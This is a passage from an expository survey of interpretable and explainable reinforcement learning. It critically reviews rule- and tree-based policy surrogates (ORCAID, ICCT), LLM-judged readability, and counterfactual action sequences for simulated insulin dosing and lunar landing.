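Showing the credits to a human supervisor may not help either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews. None improved the participants' performance, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. The cases involved fraud and other risk decisions, not machine control, but an operator approving a robot's next action could become overconfident in the same way.

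## Policies written as rules and trees (ORCAID and ICCT)

A set of Shapley credits describes only one state. To see what a policy does across a range of states, an engineer could instead write it as a short list of rules, each with a condition and a formula for the action. The engineer can train a neural network as usual and then fit the rules to it as a surrogate, or have the training algorithm adjust the rules themselves to achieve a high reward, in which case the rules are the policy.

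A surrogate's rules describe the network only as far as the two agree. Researchers usually measure this agreement, called fidelity, by the average squared difference between the two models' actions over a sample of states. Training the rules directly as the policy avoids any mismatch but limits the search to policies simple enough to write down.

### Constant leaves and linear leaves

Many readable policies are decision trees, which apply a branching series of yes-or-no tests to the state. Each path ends in a leaf that holds the output. An ordinary tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold and stores a single value in each leaf. This works well for discrete actions such as "left" and "wait", but it can only approximate a continuous function with a series of constant steps.

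The handwritten pendulum policy is τ = -8 sin θ - 2ω, clipped to the range from -2 to 2. For an ordinary tree to match it to within 0.1 newton metres everywhere, the policy's torque can vary by at most 0.2 within a leaf. Each leaf covers a rectangle in the plane of sin θ and ω, and the largest rectangle allowed measures 0.0125 in sin θ by 0.05 in ω. Covering the states in which the torque stays clear of its limits takes more than 5,700 such rectangles. A tree with linear formulas in its leaves needs only one leaf, because the policy is itself a linear formula that the motor clips.

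Ordinary trees are also poor at representing boundaries that involve several variables. The pendulum policy reaches its lower limit where 8 sin θ + 2ω equals 2, a slanted line in the plane of sin θ and ω. Tests on single variables can only approximate this line with steps, but one test on a weighted sum of sin θ and ω reproduces it exactly.

### How ORCAID builds a surrogate

In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a well-known method for turning a trained policy into a decision tree. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, VIPER produces large trees because each test uses a single variable, and it works only for policies based on a critic's Q-values. Their method, ORCAID, uses slanted boundaries and linear formulas, and requires only that the policy can be run on any chosen state. They tested it on deterministic policies trained with DDPG.

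ORCAID first runs the network and records the states it visits. Some regions, such as the area around the starting position, come up far more often than others and would dominate the fit, so ORCAID groups the states into clusters and picks cluster centres with equal probability. It then adds a little random noise to the centres and runs the network on the resulting states to get the matching actions. For the pendulum, it reduces 20,000 recorded steps to 15 clusters and draws 5,000 noisy samples from them. The noise provides examples of what to do outside the network's usual paths, which a surrogate that makes small errors will soon leave.

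ORCAID then divides up the states with a tree. Each test in the tree has the form w · x ≤ b, where x is the state, w is a list of weights and b is a threshold. This defines a flat boundary, or hyperplane, which can lie at any angle. To score a boundary, ORCAID fits linear formulas separately to the states on each side and averages the squared errors, giving more weight to the side with more states. It tries many random boundaries that pass through recorded states and keeps the best one. If the error is still too high, an evolutionary search adjusts w. ORCAID keeps splitting until the formulas fit well enough, too few states remain or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

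Every leaf holds one linear formula per action dimension, so a robot with six motors gets six formulas per region. ORCAID drops a variable from a formula if its coefficient is close to zero or if removing it barely increases the error. It then merges neighbouring regions that can share the same formulas and simplifies the conditions. In a pendulum test, merging reduced a tree's size from 69 to 59 without lowering its reward.

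The whole procedure runs inside a loop called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. A surrogate fitted to the network's runs has examples only from states near the network's path. Once the surrogate is in control, its errors lead to states outside this region and can build up, as in the earlier system where a difference of 0.1 decided whether x shrank or grew. DAgger lets the surrogate control the machine, records the action the network would have taken in each state the surrogate reaches, adds these examples to the data, and refits the surrogate.

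ORCAID's version adds a state only if the squared difference between the two models' actions exceeds half the width of the action range, and it stops if refitting lowers the reward. For the pendulum, whose action range is 4 wide, the torques have to differ by more than about 1.4. The loop therefore targets only large mistakes, although small ones can be decisive on an unstable machine.

DAgger helps more on some tasks than on others. On the pendulum, ORCAID kept 92% of the network's reward with or without it. On *Swimmer*, a simulated chain of links that swims by bending its joints, removing DAgger cut the share of reward kept from 90% to 72%. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect for ordinary trees on Lunar Lander. An imitation tree scored -285.5 without DAgger and 184.7 with it, even though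 the tree trained with DAgger had 32 leaves and the other had 256.

### Two rules for Mountain Car

*Mountain Car* is a simulated car at the bottom of a valley that has to build up momentum to climb the hill. The state consists of its position x and velocity v, and the action is a push to the left (negative) or the right (positive). Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use it to illustrate ORCAID, which reduced the trained network to two rules:

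- If condition c₀, c₂ or c₃ holds, the action is 0.8x + 0.4.
- Otherwise, the action is 0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9.

Each condition is a linear inequality in position and velocity. Before the merge, the tree had one leaf for states that met both c₀ and c₁ and another for states that met c₀ but not c₁. The same formula fitted both leaves, so merging them removed c₁.

ORCAID rescales x and v to run from 0 to 1, which makes the formulas easy to bound. The first formula always gives a number between 0.4 and 1.2, and the second between -1.4 and -0.3. The surrogate therefore always pushes the car, in a direction set by the conditions alone and with a strength set by the formulas. We can establish this for every state in the range without running the car. In the full experiment, surrogates for this task kept 98% of the network's reward on average.

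### Results on nine tasks

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three other kinds of surrogate, which were an ordinary decision tree, Cubist and RuleFit. Cubist produces rules that test one variable at a time but calculate the action with linear formulas. RuleFit combines many small rules and the original variables in one linear formula. All of them used DAgger, and each result is an average over nine runs, with three surrogates for each of three trained networks.

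The table gives the share of the network's reward that each surrogate kept, with its size in brackets. Size counts the numbers and conditions a reader has to deal with. For ORCAID, this is the number of non-zero coefficients in the conditions and formulas, plus the number of conditions. The table also includes four tasks not yet described. In *Inverted Pendulum* the policy balances a pole on a cart, in *Inverted Double Pendulum* it balances two linked poles, in *Reacher* it moves a two-joint arm to a target, and in *Hopper* it controls a one-legged robot.

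| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) | 82% (61) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) | 60% (43) |
| Lunar Lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) | 79% (137) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% (19) | 85% (848) | 82% (27) | 78% (61) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) | 7% (94) |
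| Reacher | 80% (457) | 56% (3,328) | 81% (4,820) | 42% (212) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) | 87% (109) |
| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) | 85% (287) |
| Half Cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) | 46% (721) |

The comparison with ordinary trees supports the argument for linear leaves. On the pendulum, an ordinary tree had to be more than 25 times ORCAID's size to match its reward. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replaced ORCAID's formulas with constants and changed nothing else, the pendulum surrogate's reward fell from 92% to 78%.

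ORCAID's lead over Cubist, which also uses linear formulas, is less clear. Cubist had a lower action error on seven of the nine tasks and tied on an eighth, so ORCAID's main advantage is that its surrogates are smaller. How much smaller depends partly on which models we compare. Cubist's Swimmer surrogate in the table has 110 rules and is about 45 times as large as ORCAID's, but a Cubist surrogate with at most 10 rules and a size of about 200 kept 95% of the reward.

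The policies also become harder to read as the machines get more complex. ORCAID needed 3,215 numbers and conditions for Half Cheetah, far fewer than the roughly 129,000 weights in the network but still too many for anyone to read and understand. The tests did not include the much larger Humanoid.

### When low action error does not give good control

A surrogate that stays close to the network's actions does not always perform about as well as the network, as several cases in the same experiments show. The errors below are mean squared errors in thousandths and are comparable only within a task.

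| Task | Surrogate | Action error | Share of reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Double Pendulum | ORCAID | 12 | 103% |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | Cubist | 12 | 69% |
| Hopper | Ordinary tree | 56 | 17% |
| Hopper | RuleFit | 77 | 85% |
| Inverted Pendulum | Cubist, one rule | 17 | 101% |
| Inverted Pendulum | Cubist, two rules | 12 | 63% |

On the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist have the same average error, yet Cubist loses almost a third of the reward. Its results also vary widely between runs, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute this to the task, where small deviations in the action greatly affect the poles' stability. An average over test states doesn't show whether the errors occur at harmless moments or at the few when the poles are about to tip. It also leaves out states reached only through the surrogate's own mistakes.

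A policy can copy the network's actions less closely and still earn more reward. On Hopper, RuleFit's actions are further from the network's than the ordinary tree's are, but it earns five times the reward. This may be because an ordinary tree's output jumps whenever the state crosses a threshold, although the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. On Inverted Pendulum, giving Cubist a second rule brought its actions closer to the network's but lowered its reward.

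A surrogate can earn a high reward without being faithful to the network it approximates. On the double pendulum, ORCAID's surrogate earned 103% of the network's reward, so the two can't have acted identically. A useful evaluation of a surrogate therefore has to report both reward and fidelity.

### Language models as judges of readability

The size of a set of rules is only a rough guide to whether people can understand it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six large language models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1, compare surrogates, and left a survey of people for future work. Each model received a description of the task and the full text of two surrogates, but not their rewards. The model scored both surrogates from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, such as whether the regions made physical sense and how easily a user could trace a decision, and then chose the better one.

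The judges unanimously preferred ORCAID to the ordinary tree on seven tasks and split evenly on Hopper and Half Cheetah. They also unanimously preferred it to Cubist on eight tasks, with a tie on Hopper. On the pendulum task, ORCAID's average score was 4.0, compared with 1.7 for the tree. The tree took up more than 200 lines of text, while ORCAID had four regions with one formula each.

This is weak evidence that people would understand ORCAID's rules. Several questions are about the number of regions, the number of parameters or unnecessary detail, so they partly measure size again. ORCAID was always "Model A", so the order may have influenced the verdicts. The judges also never had to work out an action from the rules, which would have produced answers that could be checked.

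### Training the readable policy itself

*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) argues that imitation is the wrong starting point for a simple policy. Differences between the surrogate and the network build up over an episode, and the simple policy may need a different strategy. For example, if a network has learned to make a robot run, the best policy that fits into a few rules may be to crawl. A policy that imitated the network would run poorly, while reinforcement learning could discover crawling.

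The policy consists of a small number of prototype states, each with its own action. Roughly, if the current state is close to a prototype, the policy takes that prototype's action. The training algorithm picks the prototypes from states the agent has visited, so a person can look at them. Only the value function, which the finished policy doesn't need, remains a neural network.

In practice the policy blends the actions. Each prototype i has an action aᵢ and a weight wᵢ that shrinks with the distance between the prototype and the current state, and the mean action is

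μ = Σ wᵢaᵢ / (Σ wᵢ + 1).

The extra 1 belongs to a default action of zero. If only one prototype is close, with an action of 2 and a weight of 9, the policy outputs 18/10 = 1.8. Far from every prototype, the weights approach zero and so does the output. A user can therefore tell from the weights when a state is unfamiliar, a signal that most networks don't provide. With only ten prototypes, the method learned a walking gait for a simulated four-legged robot with 28 state variables. It measures closeness by straight-line distance, which would make little sense for inputs such as images. Akrour and colleagues leave such inputs to future work.

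Trees are harder to train with reinforcement learning because it usually improves a policy through many small gradient steps. A hard yes-or-no test has no useful gradient, since moving its threshold slightly leaves most outputs unchanged. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) trained trees for discrete actions using soft tests. A soft test takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and gives a probability of going left or right. After training, they kept only the input with the largest weight in each test and made the test hard.

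That conversion changes the policy after training. Paleja and colleagues adapted the approach to continuous actions and measured how much performance dropped after conversion. On Inverted Pendulum, a soft tree with linear formulas in its leaves earned the maximum score of 1,000, while the hard version scored 84. In a lane-keeping task, the score fell from 469.7 to about -39,800.

Interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) solve this by using the hard tree from the start. Paleja, Niu and colleagues introduced them in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), and the 2023 paper added highway simulations and a user study. When an ICCT computes an action, each test uses one input and follows one branch. When the algorithm computes the gradient, it treats each test as soft.

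Suppose a test has weights of 2 and 1 for two inputs, a threshold term of 1, and current inputs of 2 and 3. The first input has the larger weight, so the test uses only that input and computes 2 × 2 - 1 = 3. The result is above zero, so the tree takes the left branch. The algorithm computes the gradient from the smooth version, in which the first input has a share of about 73% and the second about 27%. The second input can therefore gain weight during training and eventually replace the first.

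Each leaf holds a linear formula for every action dimension, and the designer sets in advance how many inputs each formula may use. Paleja and colleagues trained the trees with soft actor-critic, using the formulas' outputs as the mean action. After training, they used that mean as the policy's action.

A reader can learn a lot from a single leaf of their Lunar Lander tree. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above -0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero, the tree sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. Given the thresholds at which the engines fire, this leaf turns the main engine on whenever the angle exceeds about -0.1 radians and keeps the side engines off for angles between 0 and about 0.1 radians. The tree controls the lander directly, without a neural network, so these statements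 describe the policy that actually runs.

This simplicity lowers the reward. With eight leaves and one input per formula, the trees scored 190 on average, just short of the 200 that counts as a successful landing. Using two inputs per formula raised the score to 258, and using all eight inputs raised it to 300, about what a network with 68,610 parameters scored.

### Driving results

Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs on four driving tasks. In lane keeping, the policy steers a car along a curving lane. In the other three, it controls one car among simulated human drivers to keep traffic flowing on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring and a figure-8 track where cars cross in the middle. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

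| Task | Largest network | ICCT, two inputs per formula | ICCT, all inputs | Ordinary tree with DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 478.2 | 458.5 | 476.6 | 395.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 121.7 | 121.9 | 120.7 | 121.5 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,011.9 | 1,280.4 | 1,248.6 | 1,249.4 |
| Figure-8 | 1,104.3 | 1,088.6 | 994.1 | 1,113.8 |

The ICCTs with two inputs per formula had 125 to 205 parameters, compared with about 69,000 to 83,000 for the largest networks. Paleja and colleagues highlight the trees' 33% advantage on the multi-lane ring, but this compares them with the average of three networks, one of which did very badly. A medium-sized network with 3,266 parameters scored 1,239.5, about 3% behind the best trees. It is still impressive that the trees reached scores comparable to the networks' with formulas that fit on a page.

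The figure-8 results in the last column complicate the case for training readable policies directly. An ordinary tree that imitated a network scored highest there, with just 16 leaves and a constant action in each. ICCTs with constant leaves beat imitation trees on three of the paper's six tasks and lost on the other three. So constant leaves can be good enough for some continuous tasks, and imitation can produce a good readable policy when a well-trained network is available.

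A further test simulated a stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan, where the car had to join from one ramp and leave by another. Over ten episodes, a tree with four leaves, two inputs per formula and 49 parameters had the highest return of any policy, with no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. The largest network had one collision, two cases of hard braking and three unsafe lane changes. The simulator prevents crashes, so a "collision" here means braking harder than 10 metres per second squared.

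But a readable tree was not necessarily safe. Another four-leaf tree, with only one input per formula, attempted 30 unsafe lane changes in its ten episodes, while a medium-sized network attempted none. Ten episodes are too few to rule out rare accidents for any of these policies. In a second simulation, of I-280 in California, two of the trees with two inputs per formula earned significantly higher returns than the networks.

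### Can people work out what the tree will do?

Paleja and colleagues then asked 34 people, with an average age of 25, to do the calculation themselves. Each participant saw an ICCT drawn as a tree, an ICCT written out as a paragraph of rules, and a neural network with its weights. They received input values and had to work out the policy's two outputs, the car's acceleration and its lane change. Everyone did this three times per model, for a maximum of six correct answers for each model. Some participants worked with the I-94 policies and others with the multi-lane ring, and some also saw a picture of the traffic.

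On I-94, participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They needed less time with either the tree or the paragraph than with the network (p < 0.001), and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. Results on the multi-lane ring were similar. The significant differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't measure how large they are.

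Participants did not improve with practice; they were most accurate and fastest on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired or because the first questions were easier. The picture of the traffic did not make the models significantly easier to interpret either. Silva and colleagues had found a similar advantage for trees over networks in an earlier study with discrete actions, where participants also rated trees and rule lists as more helpful.

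The study has an advantage over the language-model judges because its answers were right or wrong. But it is unsurprising that people find it easier to follow a few tests and a short formula than to multiply out a network by hand, and a computer can do either almost instantly. The study did not test whether participants could spot an unsafe rule or predict where the car would be five seconds later. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that a number such as a steering angle may still mean little to an end user.

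### What a surrogate's prediction is worth

Running a deployed network already gives its next action, so a surrogate is more useful for statements about many states at once, such as "in this region, the torque never exceeds 1.8". That statement is only about the surrogate, though. If we also knew that the network's torque was always within 0.1 of the surrogate's in that region, we could conclude that the network's torque never exceeds 1.9 there.

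A surrogate's average error can hide a large error in a single state. A mean squared error of 0.01 over 1,000 test states could come from a difference of 0.1 in every state, or from perfect agreement in 999 states and a difference of about 3.2 in the last one. On the pendulum, a difference that large could mean that the surrogate applies a torque of 1.6 in one direction when the policy applies 1.6 in the other. The surrogate may well fit worst in the states that matter for safety, because those states are rare in the training data.

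A surrogate can still suggest where to look for problems in the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested this on Swimmer, whose body is symmetrical. They mirrored the condition of a rule from the surrogate and let the rule override the network whenever the mirrored condition held. If the reward went up, the network had probably failed to learn the symmetry. Mirroring single rules found an improvement in two of nine runs with one-split surrogates and in all nine with surrogates of up to five levels, where the gains were at most 2.5%. The conclusion doesn't depend on the surrogate's fidelity because the test runs the network itself.

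Deploying the readable policy itself removes the problem of fidelity. Any bound on the tree's output then also bounds what the motor receives, and an engineer can directly change a bad threshold. Small trees are also easier to verify formally. The tree does not have to be trained with reinforcement learning, because a tree trained to imitate a network can also replace it, as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest doing with ORCAID's rules. On Half Cheetah, this would reduce the reward by 22% according to their summary figures, or 16% according to a more detailed table for the same setting. It would not reduce the reward on the double pendulum.

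The I-94 tree shows an engineer exactly when the car will change lanes, but the engineer still needs a model of the traffic to know whether there will be a gap. The rules also have to refer to quantities with a clear meaning, such as a speed or an angle. A tree that tests individual pixels of a camera image would be just as exact, but almost nobody could say what its conditions meant.

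## Counterfactual action sequences for insulin dosing and lunar landing

Even an engineer who can read every rule of a policy may not know whether slightly different actions would have worked better. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to past events that would have led to a different outcome. For a patient whose blood glucose rose too high over the past hour, the change might be a slightly larger insulin dose early in that hour.

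Dong and colleagues look for such changes in whole sequences of continuous actions. They take a recorded trajectory of states and actions and search for a similar action sequence that would have earned more reward from the same starting state. Few researchers have tried this for any kind of action. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's sequence with an altered one.

### The distance between two sequences

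A continuous action has no natural alternative to compare it with, so the method needs a measure of how far a new sequence departs from the recorded one. Dong and colleagues use

D = Σ |aᵢ - aᵢ′| / (|aᵢ| + δ),

where aᵢ is the recorded action at step i, aᵢ′ is the new one, and δ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Here is the calculation for three insulin doses, with δ = 0.01:

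| Recorded dose | New dose | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.11 = 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.00 |

The total distance is 1.18. The change to the third dose is half as large as the change to the first but contributes more than five times as much, because D measures changes relative to the recorded action. That is reasonable for insulin, where giving a dose instead of none is a bigger step than adjusting an existing dose. But the result depends heavily on δ whenever a recorded action is close to zero. With δ = 0.1, the same new doses have a distance of 0.20. Dong and colleagues do not report the value of δ they used.

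The measure works less well for Lunar Lander. With the side boosters at zero and δ = 0.01, changing the main engine's setting from -0.9 to -0.1 adds about 0.88 to the distance, although the engine is off at both settings. Changing it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.20 but raises the engine's power from 75% to 80%.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) had already searched for alternative sequences of continuous actions, although Dong and colleagues write that no such method existed. It uses an evolutionary algorithm to find sequences that would have avoided a failure, such as a car crash. It measures the distance between sequences by the plain average difference between their actions, which is 0.01 in the insulin example. It also counts how many actions change and favors changing recent ones, because people tend to imagine undoing the latest events first.

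### From a search to a training problem

Ideally, the method would find the sequence with the smallest D among all those that earn more reward than the recording. Dong and colleagues replace this strict requirement with a trade-off and maximize

G(τ′) - λD,

where G(τ′) is the total reward of the new trajectory τ′ and λ sets how much reward a unit of distance costs.

This trade-off can rule out a valid answer. In their illustrative example, the recorded hour of insulin treatment earned a reward of 12.8, and the best alternative earned 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. With λ = 1, the value in their diabetes experiments, the alternative scores 13.7 - 1.13 = 12.57, while leaving every dose unchanged scores 12.8. The alternative meets the original requirement, but it outscores the recorded doses only if λ is below about 0.8.

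The method works without the equations for the patient or the lander, so it cannot calculate the best sequence directly. Instead, Dong and colleagues train a new deterministic policy, called the counterfactual policy, and use its runs as candidates. The same policy can produce different runs if the environment is random. They want the best single run but maximize the average score because that is easier, and they argue that a policy with a high average will very probably also produce a very good run. However, it may not produce the best one. For example, a policy that always scores 10 has a higher average than one that scores 0 or 16 with equal probability, but it never reaches 16.

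They train this policy with TD3. The algorithm picks a recorded trajectory, resets the simulator to that trajectory's first state, and runs the counterfactual policy for the same number of steps with random noise. It then calculates D for the whole run and subtracts λD from the last step's reward. The critics and the actor learn from these runs as in ordinary TD3.

The penalty arrives only at the end, so it gives little information during training about which actions strayed too far. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by Dong, acknowledges this limitation, especially for long or finely controlled tasks. The counterfactual policy also receives only the current state, not the recorded actions it should stay close to, so it must respond the same way to two recordings that contain different actions in the same state. But one trained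 policy can produce alternatives for many recordings, including new ones.

A variant of the method uses a fixed rule to set the actions in certain states. For example, a doctor may require 0.03 units of insulin per step whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL. The algorithm treats this rule as part of the environment. The rule sets the doses while glucose is below that level, and the counterfactual policy acts only in the remaining states.

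### Two simulated tasks

The diabetes experiments use the UVA/PADOVA simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes that Dong and colleagues describe as "FDA-approved". *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* explains that in 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical studies of automatic insulin control. This acceptance does not extend to dosing policies tested on the simulator. The policy receives the glucose level, its rate of change and the carbohydrate intake, and sets a dose every three minutes. The reward is highest between 90 and 140 mg/dL, and the penalties grow as glucose moves further outside the safe range.

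For each task, Dong and colleagues trained an original policy with PPO and cut its runs into 20-step segments. A segment lasts an hour in the diabetes task but 0.4 seconds in Lunar Lander, because the source code, *lunar_lander.py*, advances the simulation by a fiftieth of a second per step. Many of the Lunar Lander segments will therefore end well before touchdown. A higher reward in such a segment means that the lander's position, speed or angle improved slightly, but it does not show that the new actions would have prevented a crash.

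The test sets contained 18 diabetes segments and 12 Lunar Lander segments. Dong and colleagues ran each task in a single environment, with one patient or one strength of gravity, and in a multiple-environment setting with three. They repeated every experiment seven times and compared three versions of the method:

- The *free* version chooses every action.
- The *original-policy* version leaves certain states to the original policy. These are glucose levels below 100 mg/dL in the diabetes task, and horizontal velocities between -0.18 and 0.18 in Lunar Lander.
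- The *fixed-action* version applies a constant action in the same states, which is 0.03 units of insulin for the patient and a setting of (0, 0) for the lander's engines.

The baseline simply runs the original policy again from the same starting state, with no further training and no fixed states.

The first measure of success is the share of test segments for which at least one of several new runs (ten in the diabetes task) earned more reward than the recording. The second compares how much reward the method and the baseline gain per unit of change. If the method gains 2 points at a distance of 3, and the baseline gains 1 point at a distance of 2, the method does better. This measure covers only the segments with improvements to compare.

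| Task and method | Improved, single | Improved, multiple | More efficient than baseline, single | More efficient than baseline, multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, free | 53% | 44% | 67% | 86% |
| Diabetes, original-policy | 47% | 40% | 0% | 41% |
| Diabetes, fixed-action | 53% | 48% | 52% | 65% |
| Diabetes, baseline | 44% | 39% | – | – |
| Lunar Lander, free | 81% | 82% | 38% | 94% |
| Lunar Lander, original-policy | 65% | 54% | 36% | 72% |
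| Lunar Lander, fixed-action | 31% | 42% | 32% | 63% |
| Lunar Lander, baseline | 61% | 50% | – | – |

The free version did best on Lunar Lander, where the share of segments it improved was 20 to 32 percentage points higher than the baseline's. Its gains on the diabetes task are much smaller. With three patients, it improved eight of 18 segments (44%) and the baseline improved seven (39%). The reported standard errors are small, at most 3 points for diabetes, but they measure variation between the seven trials, not how much the results would change with another 18 segments.

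The fixed-action version did badly on Lunar Lander. With one gravity setting, it improved 31% of segments, about half the baseline's 61%, which Dong and colleagues describe as "slightly below the baseline". They suggest fixing actions has different effects in the two tasks because engine thrust acts immediately, whereas insulin acts slowly and for longer. The rule itself may be a simpler explanation. The source code fires the main engine only for settings above zero, so (0, 0) turns every engine off. The lander then falls without braking whenever its sideways speed is low, which is when a good approach needs the main engine to slow the descent.

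The method did not always beat the baseline on efficiency. In the seven trials for a single patient, the original-policy version was never more efficient than the baseline. In Lunar Lander with one gravity setting, all three versions were less efficient than the baseline in most of the segments compared. The free version found the most improvements there, but it usually needed more change per point of reward than a rerun did.

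Efficiency was higher in the multiple-environment setting for every version. Dong and colleagues credit the more varied training, but the original policy and its reruns also differ between the settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied training. The original Lunar Lander policy for the single environment was trained for only 3,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for the single-patient policy, so it may have been easy to improve on.

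The paper does not report the average distance, the average gain in reward, or how often the new doses prevented dangerously low glucose. We therefore know how often the method improved on the recording, but not whether the changes were small or medically important.

### Better actions or better luck?

Running the original policy again improved 61% of the Lunar Lander segments, partly by chance. The source code varies the engines' thrust randomly, and a segment counts as improved if even one of several runs beats the recording.

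The effect appears in the earlier system x' = 1.2x + a if we add a random disturbance u, drawn uniformly from -0.2 to 0.2. Suppose x was 1, the action was -0.25 and u happened to be 0.10, so the next x was 1.05. If we repeat the same action with a new disturbance, the next x is closer to zero than 1.05 in 75% of runs. With ten attempts, at least one "improvement" is almost certain, although the action hasn't changed.

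To find out what a different action would have done in that step, we have to keep u at 0.10. The action -0.35 then gives 0.95, while repeating -0.25 gives 1.05 again. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, explain that the probabilities of moving from one state to another are not enough to answer such a question. Answering it also requires a causal model of how the action and random events together produce the next state.

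In *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) use such a model to infer the disturbances in a recorded episode and hold them fixed. Their method handles continuous states but only discrete actions. They prove that finding the best sequence with at most k changed actions is NP-hard in this setting, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Gajcin and Dusparic also replay the original random events and then test whether the new actions still avoid failure under other conditions.

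Dong and colleagues present the lack of a causal model as an advantage because it makes the method easier to apply. Without such a model, however, a higher reward may come partly from different random events. Their method therefore shows that a new policy can do better from the same starting state, but not that its actions would have done better in the recorded episode.

Even a causal model can be wrong. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) give the example of a sepsis patient. According to the best estimate from the data, changing one dose prevents a bad outcome, but other models that fit the same data may still predict it. Lally and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of changes that works under every model consistent with the data and their causal assumptions. Their method requires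 a finite set of states, so it does not directly apply to continuous quantities such as a glucose level or a lander's velocity.

### A better plan is not a reason

Suppose the method finds that a larger dose at the start of the hour would have kept glucose in range. A doctor can learn from this how the treatment could have gone better, but not why the policy chose the smaller dose. The policy may have relied too much on the current glucose level, or its training may have included too few large meals.

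The method could not distinguish between these causes because it uses only the recorded states and actions, not the original policy. It would produce the same alternatives if a person had chosen the same doses. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, it helps explain an outcome rather than behaviour.

Comparing the two policies directly would reveal more about the original. *BXRL* (2026) describes a method that keeps a new policy close to the original and then compares their actions across many states. The comparison might show, for example, that a driving policy would have fewer collisions if it slowed down more often behind a nearby car. This identifies a weakness in the policy but not its cause. Different training runs may also find different, equally small changes.

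User studies of related methods give mixed results. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactual explanations have improved users' understanding of agents in controlled studies. However, Gajcin and Dusparic cite earlier research on supervised learning in which counterfactuals may have given people more false confidence than other explanations did.

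Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, showed people videos of a simulated car's actual path next to the path it would have taken after its second-best action. Participants then judged which of two goals, such as speed or changing lanes, the agent valued more. In a study with 115 people, those who saw only the videos answered 42% of the questions correctly, while those who also saw how much reward of each kind the agent expected from the two actions answered 64% correctly. Dong and colleagues' method does not provide these reward estimates.

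Dong and colleagues did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether a doctor would find the suggested doses plausible or could use them to predict what the original policy will do for the next patient.

### Using the method before acting

The method starts from a recorded trajectory, so it analyses actions after the machine has carried them out. It can analyse them beforehand only if the recording is a simulation of the future. An engineer could run the original policy in a simulator from the patient's current state, treat the simulated hour as the recording, and use the counterfactual policy to generate a better trajectory. If a small change in the doses greatly increased the reward, the engineer would have reason to review the plan before the pump delivered any insulin. Dong and colleagues did not test this use. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that compares future trajectories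 in a similar way when a user asks what would happen under another action or control strategy.

Such a warning would be only as reliable as the simulator. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions of UVA/PADOVA gave the same glucose response to a meal at any time of day, and a 2017 version corrected this. Dong and colleagues cite a 2014 description of the simulator. The length of the segment also matters. Insulin can keep lowering glucose after the hour ends, so a larger dose could earn more reward within the hour but cause dangerously low glucose afterwards.

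Failing to find a better plan would not show that the original one was safe, either. The free version found no improvement for 47% of the single-patient segments. The original doses may already have been close to ideal in some of these, and the method may have missed a better sequence in others. The experiments do not distinguish these cases, because nobody calculated how many of the segments could have been improved.

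## Internal features that drive actions in large robot models

Researchers can search for better insulin doses without looking inside the original policy's network. But to learn how a network arrives at an action, they have to examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), each layer produces a long list of activations for every token. A token is one unit of input or output, such as an image patch, a piece of a word or a step of the planned motion.

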